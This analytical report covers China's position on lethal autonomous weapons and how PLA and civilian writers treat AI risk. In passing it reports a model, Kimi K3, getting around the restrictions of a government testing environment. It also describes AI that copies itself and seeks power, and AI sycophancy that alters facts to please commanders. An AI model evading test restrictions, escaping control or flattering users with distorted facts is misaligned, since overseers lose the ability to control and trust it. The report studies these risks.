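- **Lethality.** The weapon carries enough explosive or other means to kill. This excludes scouting drones and also software that picks targets for human pilots, however many people die as a result.
- **Autonomy.** No human intervenes or has control "during the entire process of executing a task". China did not specify whether the task begins with the launch or earlier, when someone chooses the search area.
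- **Impossibility of termination.** Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. A drone with a working recall signal does not meet this criterion, although an enemy might jam the signal.
- **Indiscriminate killing.** The weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets. A weapon that tries to find military targets and often fails would probably not qualify.
- **Evolution.** The weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

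China wrote that weapons with all five features had "anti-human characteristics" and that countries could work toward a legal ban on them. It also invited more precise tests for autonomy and evolution, which suggests its diplomats knew both were vague.

The table applies the criteria to the drone that hit the water tanker, a more dangerous version of that drone, and a simple landmine. The more dangerous drone has no operator, accepts no recall signal, and keeps changing its own software in ways its designers did not foresee.

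| Criterion | Supervised drone | Dangerous version | Landmine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Impossibility of termination | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | No | No | Yes |
| Evolution | No | Yes | No |

None of the three would fall under the ban. The supervised drone meets one criterion, and its operator's 20 seconds are enough to keep it from meeting two of the others. The dangerous version meets four but still escapes, because it looks for missile launchers instead of killing everyone in its path. Even the landmine escapes, because it does not learn. (China would probably call it an automatic weapon, not an autonomous one, and other agreements deal with mines.)

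The proposed ban would also add little to existing law, which already prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. A weapon that met the fourth criterion, by killing regardless of its target, would already be unlawful whether or not it could learn. Few commanders would want a weapon that attacked everyone and could not be stopped, since it would endanger their own troops.

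The PLA has used a much broader definition for its own purposes. Kania quotes its 2011 dictionary of military terms, which defines an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Both versions of the drone would qualify. The dictionary is old and had a different purpose from the diplomatic papers, but it shows that the PLA could define such weapons without requiring them to be unstoppable or indiscriminate.

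### The critics' reading and China's reasons

Critics believe China chose its definition so that it could support a ban in principle and still build what it wants. The Lieber Institute article describes the position as comfortable and nearly free of risk, because many weapons that China is developing fall outside the definition. Using some of them could still break humanitarian law, because they might fail to recognize civilians in a crowded area. The article also notes that China's "appropriate" human involvement fits a person on the loop better than a person who approves each target.

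Kania suggests that China might also support a ban to put pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose governments are more sensitive to public opinion. The PLA's concept of "legal warfare" treats law partly as a way to restrict and discredit an opponent. This motive is possible but can't be proved from the wording of the papers, since a government that only wanted to protect its weapons programs could have written the same definition. Kania also thought the PLA was unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons without restraint, because machines that act unpredictably fit poorly with its culture of centralized command.

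Seven European countries proposed a broader prohibition in 2022. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*, they would ban lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other autonomous weapons. The ban would probably cover the dangerous version of the drone, since it would apply even to weapons that are not indiscriminate and do not learn.

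China's diplomats explained its approach in the 2022 paper. They argued that a weapon can be autonomous in some steps of the kill chain without being indiscriminate, so a general ban could weaken countries' legitimate defenses. A reconnaissance drone, for example, can fly itself without choosing whom to kill. They added that civilian industry uses much of the same technology, and that a broad definition would create more disagreements and make any result less likely.

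These are reasonable arguments against banning all autonomy, but they do not justify requiring a weapon to meet all five criteria before it is banned. For instance, a ban on lethal weapons that nobody can stop once activated would not affect reconnaissance drones or civilian software.

Chinese delegates have also denied that the definition is narrow. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a post on an internet forum, quotes researchers who interviewed some of them. These delegates expected that rapid progress would soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. AI has improved so much since then that a weapon with the second and fifth characteristics is easier to imagine. Progress makes less difference to the other characteristics, because whether a weapon can be stopped and whom it attacks depend mostly on what its designers want.

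The critics sometimes overstate how much China's 2022 paper approves. The Lieber Institute article treats any weapon that doesn't meet all five criteria for "unacceptable" as permissible with appropriate human involvement. But the paper also sets conditions for an acceptable weapon. The dangerous drone fails those conditions because nobody can suspend it, so it falls into neither category.

Many weapons could fall into this gap. For a lethal weapon, the other four criteria allow 16 combinations of yes and no. China would ban one of them. At most two could be acceptable, since an acceptable weapon must be under human control, possible to stop and able to discriminate. The 2022 paper contains no rule for the remaining 13, so their status is unclear, though some of these combinations may never exist.

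### Chinese criticism of the United States

China's complaints about military AI are often about American power. In the 2021 position paper, the government asked countries, especially major ones, not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI and never to use it to start a war or pursue hegemony. In its white paper of November 27, 2025, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, China's State Council Information Office accused "a certain country", clearly the United States, of seeking absolute strategic superiority and undermining arms control.

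The white paper presents the military use of emerging technologies, including AI, as a threat to the traditional principles and ethics of war, and attributes part of the problem to a lack of international rules. Jiang notes in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that the white paper was the first of its kind with a chapter on governing these fields. Mokry (2025) interprets it in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* as a sign that Beijing wants to shape the rules and challenge American behavior more forcefully.

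The appeal for restraint fits poorly with PLA theorists' hopes of "intelligence supremacy" over an opponent and with PLA Daily's call for faster adoption of AI, prompted by the 2026 campaign against Iran. Chinese diplomats could object to how the United States uses its weapons while Chinese officers study those weapons as a model, but the objections and the studies show more about China's rivalry with the United States than about which uses of AI Beijing would give up.

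### Votes, summits and the 2026 review conference

China has avoided voting against international rules on autonomous weapons, but its support has been limited. The table lists its choices at the UN and at a series of summits on responsible military AI. The summit documents are not legally binding.

| Date | Decision | Overall result | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action at the summit in The Hague | More than 50 countries endorsed it | Endorsed |
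| September 2024 | Blueprint for action at the summit in Seoul | About 60 countries endorsed it | Did not endorse |
| December 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons | 166 for, 3 against, 15 abstentions | Did not vote against |
| November 2025 | UN committee vote on a new resolution | 156 for, 5 against, 8 abstentions | Abstained |
| February 2026 | Declaration at the summit in A Coruña, Spain | 35 of 85 countries signed | Did not sign |

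Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the December 2024 resolution, according to the United Nations. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports that the 2025 resolution called on members of the Geneva convention to complete the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiation". This was a modest request, since it did not start negotiations or decide what an agreement should prohibit. China still abstained in committee, while the United States and Russia voted against. The full General Assembly adopted the resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), on December 1 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions.

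China had told the same committee in October 2025 that it supported negotiating a binding agreement "when the conditions are mature", according to the Lieber Institute article. It meant that countries should first agree on what an autonomous weapon is and which ones to regulate. The condition is sensible, because a treaty needs to define what it prohibits, but it also lets China postpone a treaty for as long as it disagrees with the definition.

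China's *Working paper* (2025), dated the same day as the arms control white paper, called the Geneva convention the most appropriate forum for these discussions. It supported continuing the experts' work and balancing military needs against humanitarian concerns. The convention includes the major military powers, so an agreement there would bind the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons. But its members decide by consensus, so any of them, including China, can block an agreement.

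The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026. Supporters of a treaty hoped it would authorize formal negotiations. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, said only about a dozen countries opposed a binding agreement, including the United States, Israel and Russia. The group counts 130 countries in favor (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

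The conference ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States, Russia and other military powers blocked it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary rules, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covered the technology. Delegates instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They will decide whether it should be binding only after it is drafted.

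Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the outcome as a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate and repeated its call for binding rules.

The discussion stayed in Geneva and the members put off any commitment to a treaty, which was close to what China had asked for a year earlier. Because the United States and Russia were openly opposed, China did not have to block the negotiations itself to get this result. Its past abstentions are therefore weak evidence of what it would do if the other two dropped their objections. The expert group still has to agree on which weapons to prohibit, and under the consensus rule China can insist on its five criteria.

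## How well Chinese military writers attend to safety: Western assessments

Western analysts disagree about how seriously to take Chinese warnings about military AI. In 2021 an American commission doubted that China would test its weapons properly or use them lawfully. Surveys from 2024 and 2025 found Chinese authors well aware of the dangers, but a 2026 RAND survey found that PLA publications contained little discussion of some of the gravest ones.

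### The American charge

The US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise on AI and defense. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of NSCAI's 2021 final report, found "little evidence" that US competitors had procedures as rigorous as America's for designing autonomous weapons responsibly and using them lawfully.

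NSCAI used Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012, as its standard for comparison. The directive requires senior officials to approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development begins and again before troops receive it. Commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and a weapon needs new tests if its operating state changes. The commission wrote that China and Russia had published nothing comparable and that their procedures were secret, "if they exist at all." It expected both countries to follow lower ethical and legal standards than the United States.

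NSCAI had better evidence about Russia, which had sent poorly performing unmanned vehicles into combat in Syria, than about China. For China, it cited growing autonomy in Chinese weapons and exports of armed drones such as the Blowfish A3, which its manufacturer advertised as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. An advertisement is poor evidence of how the PLA tests weapons. Whether a military keeps its practices secret or publishes a directive also doesn't show how carefully it tests. The judgment still had consequences, because NSCAI opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons partly because it thought China and Russia would probably not keep their promises.

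Takagi reports that some American experts suggested Chinese theorists overlook AI's weaknesses and overestimate what it can do. This charge is easier to check than NSCAI's because the theorists' articles are public, unlike the PLA's testing procedures.

According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, researchers at Georgetown University have since warned that heavy reliance on AI could lead the PLA to misread military or diplomatic signals. They also warn that any military might flood social media with false signals to fool an opponent's AI, which could cause unintended escalation.

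The PLA similarly accuses the United States of recklessness. After Google loosened its restrictions on military AI in 2025, an official PLA social media account warned of "immeasurable risks to the world" and told the United States not to open "Pandora's box," according to Wang and colleagues.

### Evidence that Chinese authors know the dangers

Bresnick presents Chinese misgivings about untrustworthy AI as contradicting some American accounts. Most of the scholars cited in that survey thought emerging technologies could harm strategic stability by encouraging preemptive strikes and arms races and by making escalation harder to control. Some wrote that unreliable weapons could make a conflict between great powers more likely, and that algorithms nobody can explain would be risky in nuclear command or early warning.

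The word "most" could mislead, because Bresnick concentrated on the 59 articles that discuss obstacles to military AI. A bare majority of those would be 30, or 23 percent of the 130 articles in the full sample. Bresnick does not report how many of the other 71 mention stability.

Many of the 2023 PLA Daily articles that Takagi reviewed warned about the dangers of AI, though Takagi did not select them for their doubts. These dangers included weapons that act against their operators' intentions, unintended first strikes, and fighting that moves too fast for political leaders to control. One article called for care to prevent flaws in design and manufacture, and warned against removing a weapon completely from human control. Takagi concludes that the PLA is "deeply aware" of the dangers and discusses them much as American authors do. But Takagi counts the articles on each use of AI, not those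 on its dangers, so the judgment that this awareness is deep rests on Takagi's impression from reading them.

The two surveys are good evidence that Chinese theorists do not overlook AI's weaknesses, but they do little to rebut NSCAI's criticism, which was about procedures. Some of the Chinese articles support that criticism, since writers in Bresnick's sample complained between 2020 and 2022 that the PLA lacked standards for testing intelligent weapons. If they were right, China had no settled equivalent of the American procedures when NSCAI reported.

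### What RAND found missing

Wang and colleagues found PLA authors concerned about poor data, badly trained users and enemy deception. They found little about four other problems that specialists abroad often discuss:

- **Uncontrolled AI agency.** An AI system pursues aims that nobody gave it, or acts outside human control.
- **The spread of weapons of mass destruction.** AI could, for example, help a terrorist group make a biological weapon.
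- **Political instability.** Wang and colleagues do not define this, but rapid job losses from AI could be one cause.
- **Escalation.** AI helps to start a war or makes one grow.

They describe these omissions as possible "blind spots" and suggest that Chinese and American officials or independent experts discuss them.

Wang and colleagues cannot tell why PLA researchers write so little about these problems, but offer three possible explanations. The researchers may lack interest or fail to appreciate the risks. They may discuss sensitive subjects only in classified or internal journals. Or the PLA may regard some of the problems as work for civilian safety researchers.

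What other governments should do depends on which explanation is right. Talks could help officers who have not considered a danger. If officers already discuss it in secret, foreigners who read only the public journals will think the PLA more careless than it is. If the PLA has left the subject to civilians, the civilians' findings still have to reach the people who design and command weapons. In reading PLA Daily, Lim sensibly does not treat silence about a problem as proof that the PLA has failed to recognize it.

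Some Chinese military writers do discuss the risks of AI. Shi Haiming and colleagues, whom the RAND survey cites, warned that AI weapons could start an arms race and make military intervention easier. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng asked in PLA Daily in 2025 whether people could keep artificial general intelligence under control. These few articles are consistent with the view that Chinese military writers pay "little attention" to safety, but they show that the subjects are not forbidden.

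RAND's comparison is somewhat unfair to the Chinese authors. Many of the foreign specialists who write about uncontrolled AI are based at universities or research organizations such as RAND. Comparing Chinese and American military engineers would better show whether the PLA is unusual.

### Why the surveys disagree

Bresnick found widespread worry about strategic stability, while Wang and colleagues found little attention to escalation. Both findings can be accurate because the two surveys covered different material.

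| | Bresnick | Takagi | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2020 to 2022 | 2023 | January 2024 to July 2025 |
| Publications | Journals on defense, technology and foreign affairs | PLA Daily | 16 mostly engineering journals, PLA Daily and other media |
| Authors | PLA, 20 articles; defense industry, 16; civilian universities, 12; other or unknown, 11 | Contributors to the PLA's newspaper | Mainly people with PLA ties |
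| Selection | Articles that discuss obstacles to military AI | Every article on military theory | Journals that carry many PLA authors on AI, and keyword searches of the media |
| Escalation | Most authors feared for strategic stability | Many articles warned of dangers, including escalation | Little attention |

The most likely cause is the type of publication each study sampled. Bresnick's sample included a category of articles about AI's effect on strategic stability, and it drew on the international relations journal *Foreign Affairs Review*. RAND's list has no journals in that field.

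To illustrate how large the effect could be, suppose that 60 percent of strategy articles mention escalation but only 5 percent of engineering articles do. Among 80 strategy articles and 20 engineering articles, 49 would mention it. With the proportions reversed, only 16 would, even though no author's views had changed. Wang and colleagues also had to rely on abstracts for some papers, so they would have missed any warning that appeared only in those papers' conclusions.

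*China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026), a policy brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, supports this explanation. The Chinese analysts it cites fear that AI could help a country find its enemy's nuclear weapons, leave leaders less time to decide and give them inaccurate assessments. They add that neither side could predict what the other's opaque software would do in a crisis. Several of their articles appeared in *World Affairs*, *Global Review* and *Contemporary International Relations*, none of which is on RAND's list. One, on how American military AI affects US-China stability, came out in spring 2025, within RAND's period.

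Differences in authorship may also have contributed. In Bresnick's sample, 39 of the 59 articles came from authors with no known PLA affiliation. Those articles alone could account for the majority that raised concerns about stability. Some PLA authors in the sample probably shared these concerns, since Takagi found them in the PLA's own newspaper. But Bresnick does not separate the worried authors by affiliation, so the survey cannot show how common the concern was among officers.

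A real change over time is harder to establish. It would mean that PLA authors lost interest soon after 2023, when Takagi found many warnings. Yuan's footnotes suggest a possible shift. The articles on nuclear risk from defense journals and PLA Daily date from 2020 to 2022, while the sources from 2025 come mainly from international relations journals. But a handful of footnotes is weak evidence of a trend, and one of them reads only "Chinese sources here." Searching Bresnick's journals for 2024 and 2025, or RAND's 16 journals for 2020 to 2022, would be a better test.

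### What civilian authorities say about losing control

China's civilian authorities have written much more directly about uncontrolled AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and AI, guided the publication of an AI safety framework in September 2024. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), it said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and could then compete with humans for control.

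The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which followed in September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a governance principle. In China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory described a shift from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that a standards body and the national computer emergency center released the second version, with contributions from leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. It is not binding, but an earlier version led to technical standards within months. The second version's suggested protections include "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Developers are also supposed to remove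 sensitive material about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from their training data.

The table compares this work with RAND's four omissions.

| Subject | Civilian framework of 2025 | Examples from military and defense writing |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled AI agency | AI that copies itself and seeks power | Rong and Hu on controlling artificial general intelligence |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Terrorists who learn about weapons from AI | Terrorists who acquire AI-enabled equipment, a different danger |
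| Political instability | Much lower demand for traditional labor | Fear that AI could help people undermine the Party |
| Escalation | Not among the risks that Sheehan and Singer describe | Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei's 2020 essay and some PLA Daily articles from 2023 |

RAND's suggestion that the PLA leaves some problems to civilians therefore fits uncontrolled AI and weapons of mass destruction fairly well. It fits escalation poorly if "civilians" means the AI safety community, since an internet regulator has little reason to explain how wars escalate. Most civilians who write about escalation are international relations scholars.

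Civilian work could still affect the armed forces. The 2025 framework warns that defects in an open model can spread to every system built on it. The PLA would face this risk if it adapted DeepSeek's models for military use. The framework proposes only to "strengthen" the assessment of such flaws, which gives military engineers little practical guidance.

Other protections would be hard to apply to weapons. A company can safely give its staff a button that shuts down a customer service program. If a missile has a similar control, an enemy will try to trigger it. Engineers would make the control harder to use, perhaps by requiring a coded signal, so the owner might be unable to stop the missile when communications failed.

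The civilian rules have become more specific since 2025. In May 2026, regulators told developers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior. Users are supposed to have the final say. In July, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control," according to The Straits Times. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government testing environment.

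Xi's remark should make it politically safer for officers to write about loss of control. If they still avoid the subject in public over the next few years, fear of censorship will be a less convincing explanation.

### PLA writing after RAND's survey

Since the survey ended, PLA Daily has addressed at least one danger similar to those on RAND's list. In June 2026 it called for action against the "severe threat" of AI sycophancy, a model's tendency to alter facts to suit its user's biases (Liu, 2026, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*).

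Suppose a commander believes the United States would stay out of a war over Taiwan and asks a model to assess the evidence. A sycophantic model might emphasize American speeches against foreign wars and play down the movement of American ships. The commander would become more confident without learning anything. If several headquarters used the model, each might get a different answer that confirmed what its commander already thought.

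The warning about sycophancy fills only part of the gap. Wang and colleagues had already found PLA authors worried about AI that misleads its users, and sycophancy extends that concern. But a false belief about what an enemy will do can start a war, so the warning comes closer to the escalation problem than most of the engineering papers do. Liu reported that less than seven weeks earlier, the same newspaper had urged the PLA to adopt AI faster.

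### Does awareness lead to caution?

Authors who describe AI's dangers usually want China to develop it anyway. Bresnick found that the scholars called AI a "double-edged sword" but appeared to favor new military systems, because success in developing them would give the PLA its best chance of winning a future war. At least one scholar explicitly recommended caution in applying military AI.

Some of the PLA Daily articles in Takagi's sample treat AI's present limits as temporary. They argue that a model with enough data and artificial neurons may suddenly acquire new abilities, and they cite ChatGPT as evidence. They conclude that readers should think about the new forms of war AI might bring rather than dismiss it for its current faults. These articles also predict that AI will upgrade itself at high speed and fight in ways that defy human common sense. An AI safety researcher would regard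 that as a loss of control, but the articles present it as a military advantage.

Many of the worries are also about effectiveness. Missing data, hidden backdoors and inaccurate answers could cause the PLA to lose a battle, so it has a strong reason to fix them even if it has no concern for an enemy or for civilians. Escalation is different because it can result from weapons that work perfectly. Thoroughly tested missiles, for example, can still give both sides an incentive to strike first.

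Chinese authors also often see the danger as coming from the United States. Yuan describes Chinese fears that American AI could find China's nuclear launchers and improve American missile defenses. An author who sees the problem this way may conclude that China needs more military AI.

Published warnings about the risks of military AI are weak evidence that a military is cautious. As an invented example, suppose a careful military would publish such warnings with 90 percent probability and a careless one with 70 percent probability, since essays take little effort. An observer who first thought the two equally likely should, after reading the warnings, be only 56 percent confident that the military is careful. Now suppose a careful military would publicly cancel a weapon after failed safety tests with 30 percent probability, and a careless one with 3 percent probability. One such cancellation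 would raise the observer's confidence from 50 to 91 percent. A decision that sacrifices something is better evidence than an essay because a careless military is much less likely than a careful one to make it.

Procurement records could provide some of this evidence. CSET has examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. Researchers could count how many specify a maximum error rate, tests under jamming or a way for an operator to stop the system. They could then check whether the PLA rejected products that failed to meet these requirements. The rejections would be more informative than the requirements, because an army under pressure to adopt AI quickly may waive its own rules.

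Evidence from inside the PLA would be better still, such as an approval procedure that named an office with the power to stop a weapon, or an accident report that led to changes in training. The communication channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 might also provide evidence, if China ever used it to report a failure in one of its own military systems.
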